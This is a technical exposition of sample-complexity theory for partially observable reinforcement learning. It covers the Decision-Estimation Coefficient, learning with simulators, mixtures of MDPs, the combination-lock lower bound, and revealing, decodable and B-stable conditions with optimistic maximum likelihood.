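The estimation complexity of a POMDP is therefore modest. The number of rounds needed is at most the number implied by the DEC times the estimation complexity, so if some POMDPs take exponentially many episodes to learn, their DEC must account for it. The hard part is finding policies that yield useful information, not predicting what will be observed under the policies already tried.

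### Three ways to write the simulator

In DMSO, every decision earns a reward and produces an observation. A learner with a simulator uses queries, which produce observations but no reward, to find a policy that earns a reward but need not produce any information. There are at least three ways to fit queries and policies into one protocol, and they lead to different answers.

In the final-policy version, or PAC learning, the learner makes T queries and then outputs a policy, which requires the PAC version of the DEC. *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022) defined this version with a penalty for information, and Foster, Golowich and Han later defined it with a fixed budget. For a simulator, the exploring distribution is over queries and the output distribution is over policies.

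Both papers draw the two distributions from a single set of decisions, so queries and policies have to go in the same set. A policy then returns an empty observation, and a query counts as a complete failure if the learner outputs it at the end. The original protocol does not quite allow this, because the learner always observes its reward. The variant that Chen, Foster and colleagues use does, because a separate function gives the loss of each decision under each model, whether or not the learner observes that loss.

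In the free-query version, each round pairs one query with one policy. The learner sees the answer to the query, and the policy determines its regret. The two choices do not constrain each other, so the value of the game is

min_{p,q} max_M { E_{π∼p}[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) ] − λ E_{x∼q}[ D²(M(x), M̄(x)) ] },

where x is a query. This is exactly the PAC version of the DEC, although the learner is now judged by regret. If C/ε² queries are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, the learner's shortfall after t rounds is about √(C/t), and the total over T rounds is about 2√(CT).

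In the costly-query version, the learner uses each round either to make a query, which earns no reward, or to play a policy, which gives it no information, not even the reward it earned. For example, a factory may have to stop production whenever it runs a test. If the learner makes all its C/ε² queries before it plays the resulting policy, its total regret is at most C/ε² + εT, the same bound as for turning a PAC learner into an online one. This bound is smallest at ε = (2C/T)^(1/3), where it is about 1.9 C^(1/3) T^(2/3). With C = 100 and a million rounds, ε is about 0.058, so the learner makes about 29,000 queries and its total regret is at most about 88,000.

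A more flexible schedule would not improve the rate. Take a problem with one state and two actions, where one action has mean reward 1/2 and the other has mean reward either 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ. Telling these two cases apart takes about 1/Δ² queries, and each query adds about 1/2 to the regret. A learner that makes far fewer queries picks the wrong action with substantial probability and then loses about Δ in every round. Regret is therefore at least of order min(1/Δ², ΔT), which equals T^(2/3) when Δ = T^(−1/3). If the learner could see the rewards it earned, this would be an ordinary two-armed bandit, with regret of order √T.

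The DEC gives the same rate. Suppose that its PAC version is at most C/λ for every λ. In the costly-query version, the learner can make a query with probability x and play a policy otherwise. The queries add at most x to its regret per round, and it receives information only a fraction x of the time, which has the same effect as replacing λ by λx. The value of the game is therefore at most

x + C/(λx),

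which is 2√(C/λ) for the best x. The DEC now shrinks like 1/√λ instead of 1/λ. Putting this into the general regret bound gives 3(C · Est)^(1/3) T^(2/3), where Est is the estimation cost. Foster, Kakade and colleagues find the same pattern for bilinear classes, a broad family of reinforcement learning problems, when the learner has to explore with separate policies. Some POMDPs also force regret of order T^(2/3).

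| Version | What happens in a round | DEC | Result for C = 100 and T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final policy | One query | C/λ | Final policy within about 0.01 of the best |
| Free query | One query and one policy | C/λ | Total regret of about 20,000 |
| Costly query | One query or one policy | 2√(C/λ) | Total regret of about 88,000 |

The DEC and the last column leave out constants and the estimation cost, except for the constants derived above.

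A statement about "the DEC of learning with a simulator" is ambiguous unless it specifies the version and how many queries make up a round. If the factory could run H tests during each stop, C would fall to C/H and the regret would fall by a factor of H^(1/3).

### Mixtures of MDPs are partially observable

POMDPs also arise in the theory of ordinary MDPs. The reference model in the DEC may be a mixture of MDPs in the class, and such a mixture is a POMDP because the learner never sees which MDP was drawn for the episode.

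The corridor with visible cells shows that such a mixture is no longer an MDP. Suppose the slip rate is 0.1 in half of all episodes and 0.2 in the other half. One walker starts in cell 2 and goes east to cell 3 without slipping. Another starts in cell 4, tries to go east, and slips into cell 3. Both are now in the same cell after one move. A slip is evidence for the higher rate, so the walker that slipped will slip on its next move with probability 0.167, and the other with probability 0.147. In an MDP, these two probabilities would be equal.

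Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* that mixtures of tabular MDPs (MDPs with finitely many states and actions and no other structure) are latent MDPs, which other researchers had already shown to be intractable. Foster et al. prove a lower bound of order A^min{S,H} on the DEC of this larger class, whereas the DEC of tabular MDPs is polynomial in S, A and H.

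A small example shows how mixing can make an easy problem hard. A walker passes through ten rooms and chooses one of ten actions in each. Every step after the starting room has a red room and a blue room, one "right" and the other "wrong". In a right room, one action leads to the next right room and the other nine lead to the next wrong room. From a wrong room, every action leads to a wrong room. The walker earns a reward of 1 if it takes the correct action in the last right room.

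If the colours of the right rooms are fixed, about 100 episodes are enough. The walker tries all ten actions in the first room, and the correct one leads to a different colour from the rest. It then does the same in each right room that follows. Mixing all the MDPs that have the same correct actions but different colours for the right rooms, with equal weights, makes the colour of every room after the first a fair coin flip, whatever the walker does. Only the final reward then carries information, so the walker has to guess the whole sequence of ten actions from ten billion possibilities. The construction has 19 states and a horizon of 10, so A^min{S,H} is also ten billion.

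Using a mixture as the reference model does not harm the theory for tabular MDPs. Foster, Kakade and colleagues prove that, if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the DEC is at most 26H²SA/λ for every reference model, including those outside the class. They also give an estimation procedure for tabular MDPs whose estimates are always MDPs, which avoids mixtures altogether. Mixtures cause difficulty when the adversary may also choose one as the true model.

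| Result | Where mixtures enter | Consequence for tabular MDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bound with the logarithm of the number of models | Reference model only | Polynomial bound |
| Regret bound with the logarithm of the number of decisions | Reference model and true model | Exponential bound, far above the true regret |
| Original test of whether a class is learnable | The class must contain its mixtures | Did not apply until Foster, Golowich and Han's results removed the condition |
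| Chen, Foster and colleagues' bounds that differ by at most a square | The class must contain its mixtures | Do not apply |

Mixtures of MDPs also matter when the environment can change between episodes. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues study an adversary that picks a new model from the class in every round, and they compare the learner with the best fixed decision in hindsight. The adversary can draw each model from a fixed distribution, which is the same as playing a mixture, so the worst-case regret is at least that of the hardest mixture. They also show that no other strategy is much worse for the learner. Under some technical restrictions, the DEC of the class enlarged to include mixtures determines the regret up to a logarithmic factor in the number of decisions, which makes the regret exponential for tabular MDPs.

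The class of POMDPs with a fixed number of hidden states does not contain all mixtures of its members either. With one hidden state, the observations at different steps are independent. But in an equal mixture of a POMDP that always shows "empty" and one that always shows "goal", the first observation determines all the others, so no POMDP with one hidden state can represent the mixture. However, a mixture of two POMDPs with S hidden states each is still a POMDP, with 2S hidden states.

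### Mixtures in a simulator

With a simulator, mixing has a much milder effect. A mixture draws a new MDP in every round, and in the final-policy version a round is a single query. The answer to a query therefore follows the average of the MDPs' transition probabilities for that state and action, which is itself a valid transition distribution. For example, an equal mixture of corridors with slip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 answers queries exactly as a corridor with a slip rate of 0.15 would. The reference models for a tabular class are therefore ordinary simulators, and the PAC upper bound involves no hidden state.

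This closure under mixing has three limits:

- The class must allow the reward and the next state to be correlated. If one MDP tends to give high rewards and to lead east, and another gives low rewards and leads west, their mixture links reward and direction even if neither MDP does.
- Each round must contain only one query. If the learner asks twice in one round what happens when it goes east in cell 2, the mixture gives two slips with probability 0.025. A corridor with a slip rate of 0.15 gives two slips with probability 0.0225.
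- Only the answers to queries average in this way, and the values of policies do not. A walker that starts in cell 1 and goes east twice reaches the goal with probability 0.81 at the lower slip rate and 0.64 at the higher one. The average is 0.725, but at a slip rate of 0.15 the probability is 0.7225.

The difference in how value is defined affects which theorems apply. In their main results, Chen, Foster and colleagues define the value of a decision as the average of a reward computable from its observation, so the value of a mixture is always the average of its components' values. With a simulator, the value of a policy is not the average of anything that a single query shows, so their bounds for convex classes need more than transition probabilities that are closed under mixing.

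### What a theory has to get right

POMDPs test whether a theory can measure difficulty when the learner has no visible state. Such a theory must distinguish an MDP, where the visible state summarises the past, from a mixture of MDPs, where it does not. The information ratio, a measure that Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2014, fails this test in the form that Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues study. It compares the regret of a decision with the information gained about which decision is best, so it averages together models that share the same best decision, and that average is already a mixture. They prove that this form of the ratio has the same value for a class of models as for the class enlarged to include all its mixtures, and that it equals the DEC of the enlarged class up to constants. The ratio is therefore exponentially large for tabular MDPs, even though a learner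 can learn them in polynomially many episodes.

Learning with a simulator tests whether a theory can separate the information a query provides from the reward it earns. The regret version of the DEC does not separate them when querying means giving up reward. Its bound on the average regret per round, leaving out the estimation term, is 3(C/T)^(1/3). Setting this bound equal to ε predicts that finding a policy within ε of the best takes 27C/ε³ queries, when C/ε² are enough. For C = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 2.7 billion queries instead of one million. The PAC version gives the right power of ε because it does not count the reward the learner gives up while exploring.

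## How much harder does a hidden state make learning?

Hiding the state never makes learning easier, because it only takes information away, and it can make learning exponentially harder. The standard example is a combination lock that gives no feedback until the learner has entered the whole combination.

### Deleting the states from the record

The first claim follows from the data-processing inequality. Applying the same operation to the outcomes of two distributions, such as merging some outcomes or adding noise, cannot increase the Hellinger distance between the distributions, because anyone with the original outcomes could apply the operation too. Foster, Kakade and colleagues apply this to the DEC. Processing the observations leaves the regret term of the game unchanged and can only shrink the information term. The payoff therefore cannot fall for any choices the learner and adversary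 make, so neither can the value of the game.

The argument requires that the operation be the same under every model and that the decisions and rewards stay the same. A direct comparison between an MDP and a POMDP meets neither condition. The rule that turns hidden states into observations is usually unknown, so it differs between models, and such a rule can add information, for example by including the model's name in every observation. The policies also differ, because a policy in an MDP can react to the state.

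Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, study a setting that allows a fair comparison. The learner acts on observations alone but sees the hidden states after each episode. For example, a data-centre scheduler assigns a job to a server before the job's running time is known, and can record that time when the job ends. Deleting the hidden states from the learner's data gives an ordinary POMDP with the same policies and rewards, so the POMDP's DEC is at least as large as the DEC of the hindsight setting.

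In the corridor, a walker that is told afterwards which cells it visited gets as much information about the slip rate as one that sees its cell throughout. A walker that is never told gets about 85% less information if it goes west first, and 96% less if it goes east first.

Lee and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best in about (SOH⁵ + SAH⁴)/ε² episodes when rewards are at most 1 per step, however uninformative the observations are. They also prove that some problems need about SO/ε² episodes even if the learner sees each state immediately during training. Having to act without seeing the state therefore increases the number of episodes only polynomially, whereas exponentially many can be needed if the learner never finds out what the states were.

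A POMDP lies between the two extremes mentioned earlier. A learner that sees the full trajectory needs only polynomially many episodes, while one that sees only the total reward can need 2^Ω(H), which is exponential in H. The second learner lacks both the states and the reward at each step, but the missing states cause the exponential increase. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for learners that see the states but only the total reward. For a problem with S states and A actions, its bound is about S²A²H³/ε² episodes. The paper also shows that losing the step-by-step rewards can require exponentially more episodes, but in problems where the reward is a structured function of many features.

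| What the learner sees | Episodes needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| States and the reward at each step | Polynomial |
| States and the total reward | Polynomial |
| Observations while acting, hidden states afterwards | Polynomial |
| Observations and rewards (a POMDP) | Exponential in H |
| Total reward only | Exponential in H |

### The combination lock

The lock comes from Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*. An episode passes through H levels, each with a good state and a bad state, and works as follows:

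1. The learner starts in the good state of level 1.
2. In a good state, one of the A actions leads to the next good state and the others lead to the next bad state.
3. In a bad state, every action leads to the next bad state.
4. The observation shows the number of the level and nothing else.
5. At the end, the learner receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε if it took the correct action at every level, and with probability 1/2 otherwise.

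Suppose there are three levels and the correct sequence is left, right, right. A learner that plays left, left, right makes its mistake at level 2. It sees "level 1, level 2, level 3" and then the result of a fair coin flip, exactly as it would have after right, left, left. Nothing indicates that its first action was correct, so the failure of one sequence rules out only that sequence.

With two actions and 20 levels, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 sequences. If the state were visible, there would be only 2HA = 80 combinations of state and action to try, and fewer than 300 episodes would be enough for ε = 0.1. The learner would see a bad state immediately after a wrong action at any of the first 19 levels, which would identify the other action as correct, so finding those 19 actions would take at most 19 episodes. Only the last action would require statistics, and about 270 coin flips are enough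 to distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.5 with 95% confidence.

For the hidden version, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that every algorithm fails on some lock with probability at least 1/3 unless it plays at least on the order of A^H/ε² episodes. Their proof treats each sequence as an arm of a bandit. A learner that spreads T episodes over A^H sequences plays the correct one only T/A^H times on average, and it needs about 1/ε² plays to detect a gap of ε. With the numbers above, their inequalities imply that finding the correct sequence with probability 1/2 on every lock takes at least 25 million episodes.

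A learner that already knows the combination earns the same reward whether the states are hidden or visible. Hiding the states makes the best policy harder to find but, unlike in the corridor, doesn't reduce its reward.

The lock also shows how much information can be lost by deleting the states. Take two locks, each with two actions, whose correct sequences start with different actions. If the record includes the states, one episode distinguishes the locks with certainty, because the first action leads to a good state in one lock and a bad state in the other. The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of records is then 2, the largest possible. Without the states, the distance is 0 unless the learner plays one of the two correct sequences, in which case it is about ε².

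Later versions show that neither the faint reward nor the number of states causes the difficulty. In the version that Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, describe, the correct sequence always pays 1 and any other pays 0. The factor 1/ε² disappears, but the exponential remains. Two hidden states are enough if the transition rule may change from step to step. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, likewise prove a lower bound of order A^(H−1) with small, fixed numbers of states and observations. (The exponent is H − 1 because the last action no longer matters.)

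### The lock as a bandit with A^H arms

The DEC reproduces this lower bound. Because the observations in the lock never vary, a policy that does not randomise always plays the same sequence of actions. As the reference model, take a lock whose final reward is a fair coin flip for every sequence. A lock with gap Δ differs from the reference only when the learner plays the correct sequence, and the squared Hellinger distance is then about Δ². These are the conditions of the earlier bandit calculation, with A^H arms in place of A, so the DEC is at least about

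A^H / (4λ)

once λ exceeds A^H. For smaller λ the formula would call for a gap above 1/2, which is impossible, and the adversary does well with a gap of 1/2 instead. With two actions and 20 levels, the DEC is then still at least 0.44 at λ = 100,000. A bandit with 10 arms has a DEC of at most 0.000025 at that λ.

The same substitution gives the other bounds. The PAC version of the DEC implies that learning takes about A^H/ε² episodes, which agrees with Krishnamurthy and colleagues. The optimal regret grows in proportion to T until T exceeds A^H, after which it is of order √(A^H T). *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) also derives a lower bound on regret from modified versions of these examples.

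No POMDP can be much harder to learn than the lock. Suppose the learner explores by choosing every action uniformly at random. It then plays any given sequence of actions with probability 1/A^H, while another policy plays it with probability at most 1. Since the probability of a trajectory is a product of one factor for the policy and one for the environment, switching from random play to any other policy multiplies the squared Hellinger distance between two models by at most A^H. If a model is within Hellinger distance ρ of the reference under random play, the value of every policy therefore differs between the two by at most ρ√(A^H). So if the true model is within this distance, the best policy for the reference has a value within 2ρ√(A^H) of the best possible in the true model.

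With N candidate models, the general upper bound becomes about 4A^H log N / ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. For the lock, N is A^H, so log N is only 13.9 with two actions and 20 levels. For POMDPs in general, log N grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and observations. Hiding the state can therefore raise the number of episodes to at most about A^H/ε² times a polynomial factor.

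For any fixed horizon, the DEC of a class of POMDPs therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√λ. The coarse test of learnability requires only that the DEC shrink like some power of 1/λ, so all these problems count as learnable. The test leaves out the factor A^H, which makes them impractical to learn.

### An observation has no value of its own

Many algorithms for MDPs rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the immediate reward for the best action plus the average value of the next state. An algorithm can use this equation to compute values by working backward from the last move, and a learner can use it to check a proposed value function against the transitions it has seen.

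In a POMDP, the equation fails if we replace states with observations, because the same observation can have different values. For example, the two walkers in the hidden corridor both saw "empty", but with one useful move left, that observation was worth 0.68 to one and 0.77 to the other. The equation does hold for histories and beliefs, but these have the drawbacks described earlier. Lee and colleagues therefore remark that conditions on the Bellman error, which are used in earlier theories to identify learnable MDPs, have little meaning in POMDPs.

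Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider two ways to simplify the task, but neither helps with the lock. One is to look only for the best memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone. In the lock, the observation gives the level, so a memoryless policy can play any action sequence, including the correct one, and the learner still has A^H policies to distinguish.

The other is to give the learner a list of value functions on histories that is sure to contain the right one. For the lock, the list has one function for each possible combination. That function assigns 1/2 + ε to every history that follows the combination so far, and 1/2 to every other history. Each function on the list satisfies the Bellman equation at every level before the last, whichever combination is correct. To reject one, the learner has to play its whole combination about 1/ε² times. The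 lower bound is again of order A^H/ε².

Combining the two ideas helps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that polynomially many episodes are enough if the value of each action depends only on the current observation, not on the hidden state, and transitions are deterministic. The lock violates the first condition because the correct final action is worth 1/2 + ε in the good state and 1/2 in the bad one.

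The DEC avoids this difficulty because it compares the probabilities of whole trajectories instead of using value functions of states. These probabilities are as well defined in a POMDP as in an MDP.

### Counting the policies

The need for memory also multiplies the number of policies. In a problem with two actions, two observations and five steps, with an observation before each action, there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 possible sequences of observations. A deterministic policy chooses an action for each sequence, so there are 2^62 such policies, or about 4.6 billion billion. In an MDP with two visible states and the same number of actions and steps, a policy needs one action for each state at each step, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 policies.

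Published counts vary with the convention. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) lets the first action come before any observation, which would give 2^31 policies in this example. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) lets a policy depend on past actions as well as observations, which gives 2^341. Many of those policies behave identically because they differ only after actions they would never take. Under every convention, the count is doubly exponential in the number of steps.

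However, data from random play provide information about all the policies at once, so a learner doesn't have to try them one by one. The factor in the upper bound above is A^H = 32 in this example, not 2^62. The number of policies matters more for the version of the DEC regret bound that uses the logarithm of the number of decisions. That logarithm is 43 with five steps and roughly doubles with each further step. The number of policies also matters for computation, since a planner cannot check every one.

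### What the lower bound rules out

The lower bound shows that every algorithm fails on some lock, but which lock depends on the algorithm. For any particular lock, an algorithm that happens to start with the correct sequence succeeds immediately. Therefore, no algorithm can find a near-optimal policy in every POMDP using a number of episodes polynomial in S, A, O, H and 1/ε. This holds even for POMDPs with deterministic transitions or very few states and observations, because the locks already have these properties.

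Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, note that the exponential number of samples is necessary even if we ignore computational constraints. Planning in POMDPs is a separate difficulty. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, review results showing that planning is computationally hard in the worst case even when all the probabilities are known. The lock is hard to learn, but planning is trivial once its rules are known.

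The bound does not imply that a typical POMDP is hard, or that every POMDP with poor observations is. An MDP is a POMDP whose observation is the state. In the hidden corridor with an unknown slip rate, the observations give little information, yet the DEC is 0. A short horizon also keeps the problem manageable. For example, a lock with two actions and five levels has only 32 combinations.

Liu and colleagues stress that large subclasses of POMDPs may still be learnable with polynomially many samples. Many of the conditions that define these subclasses limit how much information about the state is lost in the observation. In the lock, the good and bad states at each level produce identical observations, so an observation gives no information about which of the two the learner is in. One such condition, observability, requires that any two distributions over hidden states remain distinguishable,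 to a specified degree, from the observations they produce. Dobson and colleagues describe this as data processing in reverse.

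## Which partially observable problems can be learned with few samples?

Polynomially many episodes are enough to learn a POMDP if its observations distinguish the hidden states well enough. The main conditions of this kind differ in whether the current observation, the next few, or the last few must distinguish the states.

### When one observation is enough

The emission matrix of a POMDP has one column for each hidden state, which lists the probability of each observation in that state. For a sensor that reports which of two states is current, and is right 80% of the time, the matrix is

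| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads "1" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sensor reads "2" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If state 1 becomes more likely by x and state 2 less likely by x, the chance of reading "1" rises by 0.6x. The factor 0.6 is the matrix's smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales the length of any vector. Liu and colleagues call a POMDP α-weakly revealing if this value is at least α at every step. In the combination lock, the good and bad states at each level have identical columns, so the smallest singular value is 0.

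Liu and colleagues prove that the smallest singular value is positive exactly when any two mixtures of states with no state in common produce different distributions of observations. This is a stronger condition than every pair of states looking different. Suppose one state always shows red, a second always shows blue, and a third shows either colour with equal probability. Any two of these states differ, but an even mixture of the first two produces the same distribution as the third. The condition requires at least as many observations as states, so the hidden corridor, which has four cells and two observations, fails it.

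Observability is nearly the same condition. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) requires that, for any two distributions over states, the total absolute difference between the resulting observation distributions is at least κ times the total absolute difference between the state distributions. For the sensor above, κ is also 0.6. A sensor that shows the true state half of the time and a random state otherwise has κ = 1/2, however many states there are. Liu and colleagues show that κ lies between α/√S and 4α√O, so a bound that is polynomial in 1/α is also polynomial in 1/κ if it may also depend on S and O.

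### Looking a few steps ahead

A walker in the corridor who sees "empty" could be in any of three cells. The next move tells it more:

| Cell | Seen now | Chance of "goal" after going east | Chance of "goal" after going west |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Empty | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Goal | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Empty | 0.1 | 0.9 |

No mixture of some of these rows equals a mixture of the others, so the corridor reveals its state in two steps. To measure how well a POMDP's observations reveal its state, Liu and colleagues replace the emission matrix with a larger one that has a row for every combination of m − 1 actions and m observations. The POMDP is m-step α-weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of the larger matrix is at least α. For the corridor with m = 2, this value is √(2 − √2), or about 0.77.

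The learner needs both actions. If it only went east, it could not distinguish cell 4 from a mixture that puts 8/9 on cell 1 and 1/9 on cell 2, because going east leads to the goal with probability 0.1 in either case.

In the lock, the learner can tell the good state from the bad one only by following one specific sequence of actions all the way to the final reward. The lock therefore meets the condition only when m is close to H, and the sample bounds below grow exponentially with m.

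### Looking back

A POMDP is m-step decodable if the last m observations, together with the actions between them, determine the current state exactly. For example, suppose a ball moves round a ring with three positions, and the hidden state is its position and direction of travel. A camera shows only the position. The emission matrix has three rows and six columns, and the two columns for each position are identical, so the matrix's smallest singular value is 0. But two successive pictures also show the direction, so the problem is two-step decodable if the learner knows the starting direction.

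The corridor is not decodable for any m. A walker that leaves the goal and sees "empty" may have slipped, so it could be in cell 2 or cell 4. The lock is decodable only with m = H, because its state depends on every action since the start.

| Problem | Revealing in one step | Revealing in several steps | Decodable from recent history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor that is right 80% of the time | Yes, α = 0.6 | Yes | No |
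| Hidden corridor | No | Yes, α = 0.77 in two steps | No |
| Ball on a ring | No | If its direction affects where it goes next | Yes, in two steps |
| Combination lock | No | Only up to the final reward | Only from the whole episode |

Both kinds of condition depend on how one describes the hidden states. Splitting the corridor's goal cell into two identical copies leaves the learning problem unchanged but gives the matrices two identical columns, so their smallest singular value becomes 0 for every m.

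### Predictions in place of states

A predictive state representation (PSR) avoids this difficulty because it contains no hidden states. It uses a short list of core tests, each of which pairs a series of actions with a series of observations. The probability of a test is the probability of seeing its observations if the learner takes its actions. The probabilities of the core tests form the predictive state, which replaces the belief. The list must include enough tests that the probability of any other future is a fixed linear combination of these probabilities.

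In the corridor, three tests are enough (along with the fact that probabilities add up to 1): seeing "goal" now, seeing it after "empty" and a move east, and seeing it after "empty" and a move west. For a walker that has gone east twice and seen "empty" both times, the probabilities are 0, 0.22 and 0.68. We can recover the belief from these. For example, the probability of being in cell 2 is (0.9 × 0.22 − 0.1 × 0.68)/0.8, or 0.16. Adding a second copy of the goal cell would not change these numbers.

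The rank of a PSR is the number of independent directions in which its predictive state can vary. Every POMDP with S hidden states is a PSR of rank at most S. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) points out that PSRs also include processes that no POMDP with finitely many states can represent. Low rank alone does not make a PSR easy to learn, since the lock also has low rank. The paper therefore defines well-conditioned PSRs, in which a small error in the predictive state causes only a limited error in the predictions for the rest of the episode. It shows that this class includes both observable and m-step decodable POMDPs.

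### B-stability

Chen, Bai and Mei (2022), in *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability*, reduce the main part of this idea to a single number. A PSR is B-stable with constant Λ if, whatever policy the learner follows from now on,

error in the predicted distribution of the rest of the episode ≤ Λ × error in the predictive state.

The size of the error on the right is the sum of the absolute errors in the answers, up to a factor that depends on the number of action sequences in the core tests.

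Λ can be large when the sensor is poor. Suppose the sensor is right 51% of the time, so α = 0.02, and a reward of 1 comes later if the current state is state 1. An error of 0.001 in the predicted chance of reading "1" then corresponds to an error of 0.05 in the probability of state 1, and so to an error of 0.05 in the predicted reward, 50 times the original error. The general bound for weakly revealing POMDPs is Λ ≤ √S/α, which is about 71 here and about 2.6 for the corridor.

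For m-step decodable POMDPs, Λ is 1, but m still matters because the core tests must cover m observations, and there are A^(m−1) ways to choose the actions between them.

B-stability also covers regular PSRs, an earlier class that excludes some decodable POMDPs. Chen, Bai and Mei note that B-stability is a slightly weaker condition than being well-conditioned, which has a second requirement.

### Optimistic maximum likelihood

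The learner can exploit these conditions without ever estimating the hidden states it passed through. Optimistic maximum likelihood, which Liu and colleagues introduced for weakly revealing POMDPs, repeats four steps:

1. For every candidate model, add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the trajectories seen so far. The total is the model's log-likelihood.
2. Keep every weakly revealing model whose log-likelihood is within a margin β of the highest one.
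3. Choose the policy and the remaining model that together promise the highest value.
4. Play that policy for an episode and add the trajectory to the data.

Suppose two models differ only in the probability of one observation, which is 0.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second, and the margin is 5. If the learner makes this observation 52 times in 100 tries, the log-likelihoods differ by 1.2, so the learner keeps both models. If it makes the observation 510 times in 1,000 tries, they differ by 16, so it discards the second model.

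Liu and colleagues set β to about H(S²A + SO) times a logarithmic factor, which is roughly the number of unknown probabilities. The true model then stays in the set with high probability, and while it does, the chosen model assigns the chosen policy a value at least as high as the true optimum. The policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at most the amount by which the model overestimates its value. If the overestimate is small, the policy is nearly optimal, and if it is large, the model makes wrong predictions about the policy the learner is about to play, so the new data will be evidence against the model.

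When a single observation is not enough to identify the state, the promising policy may never take the actions that reveal it. The multi-step version therefore plays H − m + 1 variants of the policy in each round, each following the policy up to a different step and then acting uniformly at random. In the corridor with H = 3 and m = 2, one variant acts at random from the start and the other after the first move. A random sequence of m − 1 actions matches any given sequence with probability 1/A^(m−1), which is why the bounds contain a power of A that grows with m.

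### Why prediction errors add up slowly

The likelihood test guarantees that, for every model in the set, the squared prediction errors on past policies add up to at most about β. But the learner plays a new policy in each episode, and its predictions for that policy could in principle be poor every time.

A simplified case shows why it does not. Suppose every policy leads to one of d situations, and the model's predictions for one situation imply nothing about the others. If the learner has met a situation n times, the model's error there is at most √(β/n). Adding this up over n visits gives about 2√(βn). If k episodes are spread evenly over the d situations, the total error is about

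2√(βdk).

With β = 10 and d = 4, the total is about 1,265 after 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.13 per episode. After a million episodes the average is 0.013.

In a POMDP the situations are histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. However, all predictions that follow a history are linear functions of its belief, which has only S entries. If a new history's belief is a combination of earlier beliefs with moderate coefficients, the model's errors there are the same combination of errors that the data have already limited. A large new error requires a belief in a direction that earlier beliefs did not cover, and there are at most S independent directions. In the corridor, the beliefs for all 550 billion histories at step 20 span at most four.

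The proof turns this picture into an inequality about products of matrices. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as a product with one matrix for each step, and split the total error into one term per step. The constant α enters because the data limit errors in the distribution of observations, while the argument needs to limit errors in the distribution of states. Moving from one to the other can multiply an error by up to about √S/α. (A general condition named SAIL extends the argument beyond POMDPs.)

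For POMDPs that reveal their state in one step, regret is of order √T times a polynomial in S, A, O, H and 1/α. In the multi-step version, the total shortfall of the chosen policies is of the same order, but the learner plays randomized variants of them, which may earn much less reward. The learner can still find a good policy, and if it explores first and then plays that policy, its regret is of order T^(2/3).

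### How many episodes are enough

The first bounds were polynomial but very large. Chen, Bai and Mei sharpened them by working with squared errors, where Liu and colleagues had summed absolute errors, and by choosing better norms. For total rewards of at most 1, and up to logarithmic factors, their bounds are:

| Class | Episodes needed to come within ε of the best |
|---|---|
| B-stable PSR of rank d | dAUΛ²H² log N / ε² |
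| m-step α-weakly revealing POMDP | S²A^m H² log N / (α²ε²) |
| m-step decodable POMDP | dA^m H² log N / ε² |

U is the number of action sequences in the core tests, and N is the effective number of models. In the last row, d is the rank of the transition matrices, which is at most S. For weakly revealing POMDPs, the best earlier bound contained A^(6m−4)/α⁴ in place of A^m/α². With ten actions and m = 2, the factor that depends on A falls from 100 million to 100.

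Optimistic maximum likelihood, posterior sampling, and a version of Estimation-to-Decisions with separate exploration all reach these bounds. The third connects POMDPs to the DEC. Earlier in 2022, Liu and colleagues wrote that it was highly unclear whether general theories covered weakly revealing POMDPs. Chen, Bai and Mei showed that the PAC version of the DEC covers them, because it is small for every B-stable PSR.

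For m-step revealing POMDPs, this DEC is at most of order SA^m H²/(α²λ), if one measures α in a suitable norm. The estimation cost of a POMDP whose rules may change from step to step is about H(S²A + SO). Multiplying the two, as in the general upper bound, gives about

S²OA^m H³ / (α²ε²)

episodes when there are at least SA observations. This agrees with the best upper bound that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, report.

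### How many episodes are necessary

Liu and colleagues showed that some dependence on 1/α and on A^(m−1) is unavoidable, but their lower bounds did not grow with S, O or 1/ε. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove much stronger ones. Leaving out H and logarithms, and assuming that O is at least SA and that trying every action sequence would take even longer, the bounds compare as follows:

| | One-step revealing | m-step revealing, m at least 2 |
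|---|---|---|
| Episodes, upper bound | S²OA / (α²ε²) | S²OA^m / (α²ε²) |
| Episodes, lower bound | S√O A / (α²ε²) | (S^1.5 + SA) √O A^(m−1) / (α²ε²) |
| Regret, upper bound | SO√(AT) / α | (S²OA^m/α²)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Regret, lower bound | √(S√O AT) / α | (S√O A^m/α²)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

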